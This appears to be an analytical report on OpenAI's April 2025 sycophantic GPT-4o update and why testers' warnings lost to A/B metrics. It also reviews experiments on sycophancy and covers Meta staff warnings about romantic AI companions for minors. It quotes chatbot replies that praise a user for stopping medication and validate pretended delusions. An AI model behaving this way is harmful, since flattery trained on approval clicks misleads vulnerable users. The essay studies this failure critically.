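OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the way a chatbot mirrors its user, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

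This gap was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company also says its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so they did not need to start from scratch.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company had just trained the update on the same kind of click. When a model trained to win approval wins more of it, that shows the training worked, but it is little evidence that the model's advice is good. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model still told people when they were wrong.

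The expert testers provided such a check, though an imprecise one. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Complaints about a chatbot's tone overlap with complaints about sycophancy. A tester who finds the chatbot gushing has noticed part of the problem, but may not realize that it might also praise a dangerous plan. The label still matters, because OpenAI staff could have checked a report of sycophancy directly against the Model Spec. A single example of the model endorsing something foolish would have made the concern much easier to act on, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone asked the testers for one.

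### The choice OpenAI says it faced

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B test results. It chose to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which it later called "the wrong call".

This admission establishes that whoever made the decision at OpenAI knew the testers were uneasy and weighed that against the ratings. The Bing case lacks such evidence, since a user's complaint apparently never reached the launch team.

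OpenAI could have investigated before deciding, although it describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. Staff could have written a few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, then compared the old and new versions' answers. That would have taken perhaps a day or two and would very likely have revealed a difference that users noticed within hours. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions a deadline that would have ruled this out. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so a short delay would probably have done the company little harm.

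### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. It now regrets that it didn't announce the update properly and that its release notes gave too little detail. Altman did mention the update on X that Friday, writing that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users soon posted examples to the contrary. Willison (2025) quotes a reply to a Reddit user who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and, according to the post's title, advised him to put $30,000 into the business. CNN (2025) reported on a user who had saved a toaster instead of some cows and cats in a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT told the user that this was "not 'wrong'" and merely revealed what the user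 valued.

Another user told the chatbot, "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey." It answered, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined to comment on this case, according to Gerken in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

Users chose these examples because they were funny or alarming, and some had set out to provoke the model. VentureBeat (2025) cites a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions when ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. These posts aren't evidence of how often the model answered this way. But a pretended delusion is a fair test, because ChatGPT had no reliable way to tell it from a real one. The reply about medication is the most serious example, whether or not that user was sincere, because the same answer could lead a sincere user to stay off a drug they needed.

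OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. Willison compared leaked copies of the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours to reach all users.

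OpenAI's explanation changed several times that week. VentureBeat reported that Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers said that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

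OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed training that relied too heavily on "short-term feedback" and took too little account of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention the expert testers or the A/B test. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. She said the flattery was unintentional and also blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's account of the session does not mention any doubts before the launch.

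The public learned of those doubts on Friday 2 May, when OpenAI published its full postmortem. Journalists and users had mostly been asking about the model's behaviour and its system prompt, so OpenAI could have given only a technical explanation. Its choice to reveal that its own experts had sensed a problem is a reason to trust that part of the account, because the disclosure made the launch look worse.

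### The New York Times reconstruction

In November 2025 the New York Times published a fuller history, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which Khaleej Times republished. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

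By this account, engineers created many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when OpenAI had to decide.

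Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, oversaw the update. In early 2023, OpenAI had hired a company to measure how often people used the chatbot. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

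The article drew on dozens of interviews and six months of hindsight, but it does not name the person who approved HH, and OpenAI's postmortem attributes the decision only to "we". Turley is the obvious candidate. The article quotes him on the use of metrics and on the rush to repair the damage, but does not say whether he heard the team's objection. Altman announced the update, which is not evidence that he knew of any doubts about it.

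The reporters also found an earlier sign from March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to some of his lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar" as new behaviour that deserved attention.

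The emails were easy to misread because their writers were delighted with the product. They were also about versions of GPT-4o that came before HH. But Kwon spoke on the record about his own company, so his statement is strong evidence that, about a month before the April launch, some leaders had noticed a change in how ChatGPT dealt with people. The article does not say whether the people choosing between the candidates knew of that concern.

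### Where the two accounts differ

| | OpenAI's postmortem | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | One candidate, made by combining many adjustments | Many candidates, with HH the winner in A/B tests |
| Testers' concern | Tone and style; behaviour that "felt" slightly off | Excessive validation; eagerness to prolong a conversation |
| Sycophancy before launch | Staff had discussed it, but testers did not explicitly flag it | Model Behavior had a Slack channel about it |
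| A/B result | Users liked the update | Users preferred HH and came back to it more often |
| Decision owner | "We" | Turley oversaw the update; no named approver |
| Training fault | Several changes together weakened the primary signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | "More balanced" | Also sycophantic |

OpenAI's account is the better source on the training and the repair, and it directly admits that the company considered the testers' doubts and set them aside. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add the competition between candidate versions, the people involved and the rate at which users returned. OpenAI had mentioned "usage patterns" only as one of the things its A/B tests usually measure, and it did not disclose what those patterns were for this update.

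The most important disagreement is over whether anyone flagged sycophancy before the launch. If Model Behavior discussed HH's flattery before then and called it sycophancy, OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it is at best true only of what testers entered in their reports. But the article doesn't date the Slack channel. The team could have created it months earlier to discuss GPT-4o in general, which would fit OpenAI's remark that staff had talked about the risk for a while. The date of the channel's first message, and any messages about HH before 25 April, would show which account is closer to the truth.

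The evidence for the team's objection is also weaker than the evidence for the A/B result. Four employees described the return rate, but only one member of Model Behavior described what the team had said about HH. That description closely resembles the wording of OpenAI's postmortem, which had been public for six months and may have shaped the person's memory. The detail about validation and prolonged conversations is new and plausible, but someone who had since seen the public reaction to HH could easily remember a vague unease as a precise diagnosis.

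Later accounts describe a stronger warning than the original reports did. The Decoder wrote in its article on GPT-4o's retirement that a team had warned about the update's sycophancy and that management "overrode those concerns because engagement metrics took priority". Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe a manager overriding anyone, and neither they nor OpenAI report that a tester recommended against the launch. In that respect, the objection was weaker than the one at Google, where two people told the Times that reviewers had recommended blocking Bard.

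### The version that OpenAI restored

Altman had written on the Sunday night that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". They included the version OpenAI was about to restore, a March update that staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's postmortem nevertheless gives the impression that the rollback solved the immediate problem.

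HH was therefore an extreme case of a fault already present in OpenAI's product. This may help explain why the testers' doubts sounded minor, since anyone comparing HH with GG would have seen an already too agreeable model become more so. The A/B result is also weaker than it looks, because it could show only that users preferred HH to another sycophantic version.

The evidence limits how much harm can be attributed to the April launch. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH, the April version, was in general use for only about four days, and the article does not link these cases to HH specifically. GG was the default before and after HH, so it reached people for much longer. The company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and did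 not yet search for signs of distress, so they did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model on 13 February 2026.

### An honest misjudgement or an overruled warning

Lambert makes the best case that the release was an honest mistake. Researchers naturally trust what they can measure, and he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to check before the release, nearly all of which looked good. The evidence against release was the impressions of a few testers. He writes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that many programmers disliked the manner of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though its faults were minor.

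Lambert disagrees with the many respected people in the field who told him they thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. The people who train the behaviour of models at the leading companies had told him that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar". The timing also fits his view, because OpenAI began to correct the model about two days after finishing the rollout, before it could have learned much about the update's effect on long-term use.

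But Lambert's sources train models, and the product team also had a say in which model to release. A team that makes several versions and favours the one people return to most may choose the most flattering version, even if nobody trained for return visits. Lambert could be right about the trainers' motives even if the return rate helped HH win.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to override the vibe checks because of results from automated evaluations and A/B tests. His criticism does not depend on OpenAI having had a bad motive, and it is close to OpenAI's own conclusion that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

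OpenAI arguably had reason to distrust frequent use as a sign of quality. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. Those who used it the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, the people comparing the candidates could have treated a higher return rate as a warning sign if they knew about the study.

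The concern predated ChatGPT. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, noticed that people were confiding in Replika, a companion app built on the company's language model, and tested the model. It sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether Replika should have access to the technology, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

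OpenAI's answer, from its spokesperson Hannah Wong, is that it pays attention to whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is true of someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet, but the opposite would be true of someone who returns because ChatGPT keeps telling him he is a genius, and a daily return rate does not distinguish between them.

The critics' strongest evidence of commercial pressure comes from after the launch. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told employees that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI still cared a great deal about usage six months after the rollback, when it knew far more about the risks. But OpenAI may have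 felt less pressure in April, so the evidence can't establish why it launched the update then.

On this evidence, OpenAI put more weight on metrics that counted approval and return visits as success than on a vague warning from people whose job was to notice such problems, but it did not knowingly release a dangerous model to increase use. The warning was weak partly because of OpenAI's own choices. The company knew that GPT-4o tended to be sycophantic and had written a rule against it, but had not built a test that could have scored the behaviour that made the testers uneasy. "Honest misjudgement" is therefore too generous a description, even if everyone involved believed that HH was the better model.

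Notes from the launch decision would show whether anyone argued for releasing HH because users returned to it more often, or whether the return rate was only one good result among many. Those notes may still become public. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

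## Why testers' impressions lose to launch metrics

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update after giving more weight to good test scores and user ratings than to a few experts' feeling that something was off. An executive can side with the numbers without being careless or greedy, because numbers are usually the better evidence. But the usual launch metrics are poor at detecting some kinds of fault, and an experienced tester's unease may be the only sign of them before release.

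### Thresholds and owners

Staff can compare a launch metric, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, with the previous version's. If they agree beforehand that a drop of one point will delay the launch, everybody knows that a drop of two points will too. Someone is also usually responsible for the metric. A manager whose targets include daily users will ask about them at the launch meeting and want an explanation if they fall.

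OpenAI says its vibe checks involve "judgment and taste". It also admits that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it already tracked. A tester who objects under such a process has to show that the fault is serious and persuade colleagues that this kind of fault should count at all.

Numbers also lose less meaning than impressions as they move up an organisation. A manager can copy a result such as "users preferred the new version by 54 to 46" into a one-page summary almost intact. But a tester's account of a strange conversation may shrink to "some concerns about tone". An executive who reads that can't tell whether the tester disliked the exclamation marks or saw the model praise someone for giving up their medication, and may not ask if the launch is a few days away.

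### What averages and small tests miss

Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 1,000, and each of them gives a thumbs-down instead of the thumbs-up they would otherwise have given. If approval was 80 per cent before, it falls to 79.9. In an A/B test with 20,000 users in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about 0.4 points, so no analyst would notice the drop. It would be even smaller if some of the harmed users were happy with the product and still gave a thumbs-up.

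Serious cases do seem to be about this rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for chats that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution or their claims to a grand spiritual identity. The researchers could not see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for harm, and actual harm may be much rarer.

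Searching a test for individual serious cases is better than relying on averages, but the size of the test still limits what a company can learn. If the true rate of serious cases is p, the chance of finding none among n independently sampled users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A company that finds no serious case among 20,000 users can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 20,000. Among 500 million users, that upper limit is 75,000 people.

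The true number could be zero. But the calculation assumes that staff recognise every serious case in the test, that the test users resemble the wider public, and that the harm appears before the test ends. A test would need three million users to bring the limit down to one in a million, which would make it hard to distinguish from a launch.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to expert testers, because they don't sample at random. A tester who spends an afternoon pretending to be a paranoid user may find a fault that would affect one ordinary user in 10,000. That result shows that the fault exists, even if thousands of users are satisfied, but not how common it is.

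### When users enjoy the fault

Ratings are even less reliable when the fault makes people like the product more. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether sycophancy does this and how flattering answers affect people's judgement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of their conduct. Compared with the participants whose chatbot disapproved, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

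In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. In all three experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher.

One of these experiments also made some of the chatbot's replies warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. The change in tone did not significantly affect how much people thought they were in the right. A company that responds to an objection about a model's tone could therefore fix the tone without changing the harmful part of the model's behaviour.

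But Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one, so criticism may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

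In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This doesn't contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but some of the effect they found may have come from the disapproving chatbot prompting people to reconsider.

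Users may also be unable to report the fault when asked. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their views on subjects such as gun control, then were randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them. Brief chats with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one had the opposite effect. Yet participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. Answers to a survey question about bias could therefore favour the worse model.

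Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in Anthropic's feedback data. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment because they come only from people who chose to give feedback, but they are the kind that developers collect.

### Where more flattery stops helping

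Sycophancy can lower a model's score on some tests. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four characters. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version with 8.7 per cent.

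The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly. The experiment could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler manner, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its content.

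*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the largest piece of evidence against the gloomier view. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. But on average, people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between those leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate.

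Another version of the chatbot had instructions to make people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The gap was not significantly different from when people decided alone, so the extra flattery apparently cancelled the benefit of the advice. Participants rated this version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable.

A chatbot may be better than no advice but still much worse than a more honest chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to discover the rule behind number sequences. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an unmodified GPT model. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what users already believed, so they seldom saw one that exposed their mistake.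 This comparison is closer to a launch decision than the comparison with no advice, because a company deciding whether to release an update is comparing one source of advice with another.

The experiments suggest that people rate a chatbot lower when it contradicts them but do not reliably rate it higher when it flatters them more than usual. An update that corrects sycophancy may therefore look like a step backwards in an A/B test. OpenAI saw something similar in August 2025, when users protested at losing GPT-4o.

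It is harder to explain why users liked the even more flattering April update. Perhaps instructing a model to flatter people makes the flattery obvious enough for participants to notice. Training on users' clicks and then choosing between candidates by A/B test, as OpenAI did, could select for flattery that people enjoy without recognising it.

### Harm that appears later

Users normally rate one answer or one conversation, soon after it happens. Some people in the study by Sharma and colleagues had sent messages that Claude drafted for them, and later regretted it. One phrase they used was "it wasn't me". A rating given when Claude produced the draft could not have reflected that regret.

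Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. Participants with the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral version, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

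The difference in satisfaction is small and was not one of the study's main outcomes. Participants spent no less time with other people, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics where uncritical support could do some damage. Still, a company that looked only at ratings of the conversations would have seen a clear success. Running its test for three weeks would not have revealed the problem unless the company also asked about participants' relationships with other people, as the researchers did.

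### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They show how the same A/B result can either answer a tester's objection or leave it standing.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a company's updates have a serious defect. Its testers object to 60 per cent of the defective updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Sound updates get a good A/B result 80 per cent of the time. Defective updates get one only 30 per cent of the time if users dislike the defect, but 90 per cent of the time if they like it. The example assumes that the testers and the users in the A/B test react independently to any given update.

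| Out of 1,000 updates | Defective | Sound | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Testers object | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Testers object, good A/B result, users dislike the defect | 9 | 152 | 6% |
| Testers object, good A/B result, users like the defect | 27 | 152 | 15% |

An objection raises the chance of a defect from 5 to about 14 per cent. If users dislike the defect, a good A/B result lowers the chance to about 6 per cent, and the executive can reasonably feel reassured. If users like the defect, the same result raises it slightly, to about 15 per cent. The result is therefore reassuring only if a defective update would have done badly in the test, and a high score doesn't show whether it would have.

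Holding an update back is right when the chance of a defect, multiplied by the harm from a bad launch, exceeds the chance that the update is sound, multiplied by the harm from delaying it. If the chance of a defect is 6 per cent, a bad launch must do about 17 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay to justify holding the update back (152 divided by 9). At 15 per cent, it must do only about 6 times as much (152 divided by 27).

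A factor of six is an easy test to meet for a change to a chatbot's personality. A week's delay means users keep the current product a little longer, while a bad launch may expose millions of them to harmful advice. The balance could be different for an update that fixes a dangerous security fault, because delaying it would also leave users exposed.

### Why companies still need the metrics

Testers' impressions are noisy. In the invented example, 190 of their 220 objections concern sound updates, so stopping a launch after every objection would block more than six sound updates for each bad one. If testers instead objected to 40 per cent of sound updates, an objection would raise the chance of a defect to only about 7 per cent.

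Giving each tester a separate veto would be worse. If five testers worked independently and each objected to 20 per cent of sound updates, about 67 per cent of sound updates would draw at least one objection. Either the company would reject most of its improvements, including fixes for earlier faults, or testers would learn to keep quiet about anything less than a disaster.

Testers also disagree, and they are a small and unusual group. Someone who talks to chatbots all day may be tired of a friendly manner that a new user finds helpful, and may notice a change of style simply because it is a change. User ratings partly correct for this, since people can often tell when a product has improved. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not know which OpenAI model they were using, but they rated GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

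Even wide agreement among experts can be misleading. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how the ordinary chatbot would affect people's decisions if it was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3 per cent expected it to push people further in the direction they were leaning, but it did the opposite. The researchers had read a description of the experiment but had not used the chatbot, so their forecasts are not equivalent to a tester's impressions. The result is still a good reason to measure an effect before stopping a product because of it.

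These are strong arguments against letting testers' unease alone decide a launch, but much weaker arguments for ignoring it, because a company can also use testers' objections to choose what to test next.

### Making impressions count

Companies could give testers' impressions more weight without giving each tester a veto. They could collect structured ratings, record dissent, require a reply to it, and run a follow-up test. There is little evidence from AI launches that these methods work, and the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic, a few episodes, and research done for other purposes.

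With structured ratings, each tester compares the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Testers score particular qualities, such as flattery or willingness to contradict the user, before hearing their colleagues' opinions, and add an example for any poor score. The company can then count objections. Suppose five testers have the same error rates as in the worked example, and the company acts only when at least three object. It will then act on about 68 per cent of defective updates but only 6 per cent of sound ones, and a majority objection raises the chance of a defect from 5 to about 38 per cent.

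That calculation is optimistic because it treats the testers as independent. Testers with the same training may miss the same problems. In the survey by Conlon and Schwardmann, the share of experts who got the direction wrong was very similar across fields and levels of seniority. A company would learn more from five testers with different backgrounds than from five members of one team.

Recorded dissent means the tester's objection reaches the decision owner in the tester's own words. This would prevent a dispute like the one over what Google's executives read about Bard, though it would not make the objection more accurate. The other side in a lawsuit can demand such records during discovery, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write the objection down. However, a written objection with a good answer could also help the company defend itself.

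The decision owner would have to reply in writing, explaining why the launch should go ahead despite the objection. A useful reply has to address the tester's actual concern. If the tester thought the model pleased people too much, "Users liked the new version" would not be enough. The requirement could easily become a formality, with the same sentence pasted into every file. Still, Mira Murati's check with OpenAI's general counsel over GPT-4 Turbo shows that asking directly can help.

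The evidence is strongest for follow-up tests. The four versions that Naveed and Fain compared scored almost the same on a standard test of general knowledge, between 53 and 54.3 per cent, so it could not have revealed which one was sycophantic. A second test, in which each version was repeatedly pressed to give a wrong answer, separated them easily. A company that had only general knowledge tests would have seen good scores for all four, and a tester's complaint would have been a sound reason to run the second test.

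A follow-up test has to measure the behaviour that testers complained about. The two sycophantic versions each validated users in about 94 per cent of responses. But when the researchers presented the same conflict from each person's side, the more sycophantic version told both people they were not at fault in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the milder one. A test that counted only validating language would have missed this difference. Instructions made these versions differ sharply, so detecting a difference after an ordinary update might take many more prompts.

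Suppose the company in the worked example responds to the objection by running a test that flags 80 per cent of defective updates and 10 per cent of sound ones. If users like the defect, the chance that the update is defective is about 15 per cent before the test. A bad result raises that chance to about 59 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 4 per cent. Either result would make the decision much easier than arguing over whether to trust the testers or the users.

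After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. That gives testers' impressions a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI did not explain how strong a signal has to be to stop a launch, or who judges that.

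## Staff warnings about sexual content: Meta's AI companions and xAI's Grok

In early 2024, child-safety staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, warned that some of the AI companions the company was working on would sexualise children. These companions are chatbots that play a character and can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The warning was much more definite than that of OpenAI's testers, who could say only that the company's April 2025 update felt off. Everyone involved at Meta could understand the warning without a better test, but they disagreed about what the company should permit. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reportedly decided part of the dispute against the safety staff.

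### The messages from early 2024

The evidence comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. Meta had not yet released the companions, and chatbots came into the case late. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta called them irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. Meta also said it could not produce the chatbot records with only two months left for gathering evidence. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025.

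A court filing made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public on 26 January 2026. Torrez's office chose which ones to cite, so messages that help Meta may be missing. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes a January 2024 message in which Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said he did not believe that "a product that creates U18 romantic AI's for adults is advisable or defensible". "U18" means under 18, so he was objecting to adults having romantic conversations with characters that portrayed minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these companions because "it sexualizes minors".

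Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, was more worried about teenage users. He thought sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

Other staff wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. In March 2024 one employee wrote to another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but the leaders of the generative-AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". In the same exchange, the employees discussed colleagues' work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

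Reuters says only that the companions were released in early 2024. Sinha probably wrote before the release, and Meta was still developing the romance chatbots in March, so both objections came early enough to change the product. The argument over parental controls may have continued after the first companions were available.

### What Zuckerberg reportedly wanted

The filing cites no message or memo by Zuckerberg and presents his views only through other employees' accounts. In February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted in the public version relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. Zuckerberg also reportedly thought adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance.

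Zuckerberg appears more permissive in a summary of a meeting on 20 February. According to the summary, he wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", make Meta "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

| Question | Safety and policy staff | Zuckerberg, according to other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with under-18 characters | Block them | Block them |
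| Explicit chats with teenagers | Objected to sexual companions | Block them for at least younger teenagers |
| Romantic chats for users under 18 | Objected to romantic companions | No view quoted; employees were building them |
| Sexual conversation with adults | Apparently proposed tighter limits | Allow more of it |
| Parents' power to switch the chatbots off | Pushed hard for it | Rejected it |

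The Reuters headline that Zuckerberg "blocked curbs" therefore fits parental controls much better than it fits Sinha's objection, on which he and the safety staff seem to have agreed. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even these documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit companions not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. Stone is right about those two points, but his reply does not address parental controls or romantic companions for teenagers.

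The phrase "less restrictive than proposed" suggests that Zuckerberg had heard a proposal for tighter rules and wanted looser ones. If so, at least part of the safety staff's case reached the decision owner. It is uncertain whether the same was true of Google's reviewers and the Bard launch. Zuckerberg may still not have read Sinha's message. The only specific example in the quoted summary concerns adults, so he may not have been asking for looser rules for teenagers.

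"Mark decision" is weaker evidence because it is an employee's report of what the generative-AI leaders had said about Zuckerberg. He may have considered parental controls and refused them, or he may have made a more general decision that the leaders cited to end an argument. A message from Zuckerberg or sworn testimony from one of those leaders would be much better evidence.

Jurors in New Mexico watched Zuckerberg's recorded deposition on 4 March 2026. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) covers his testimony on addiction, targets for the time teenagers spent on Meta's platforms, and cosmetic filters, but not chatbots. Zuckerberg had lifted a temporary Instagram ban on filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, saying he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves". He had not found the anecdotal examples of harm convincing. His reasoning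 resembles that in the February meeting summary, which makes the summary more believable, although he was testifying about a different product.

### A dispute over what to allow

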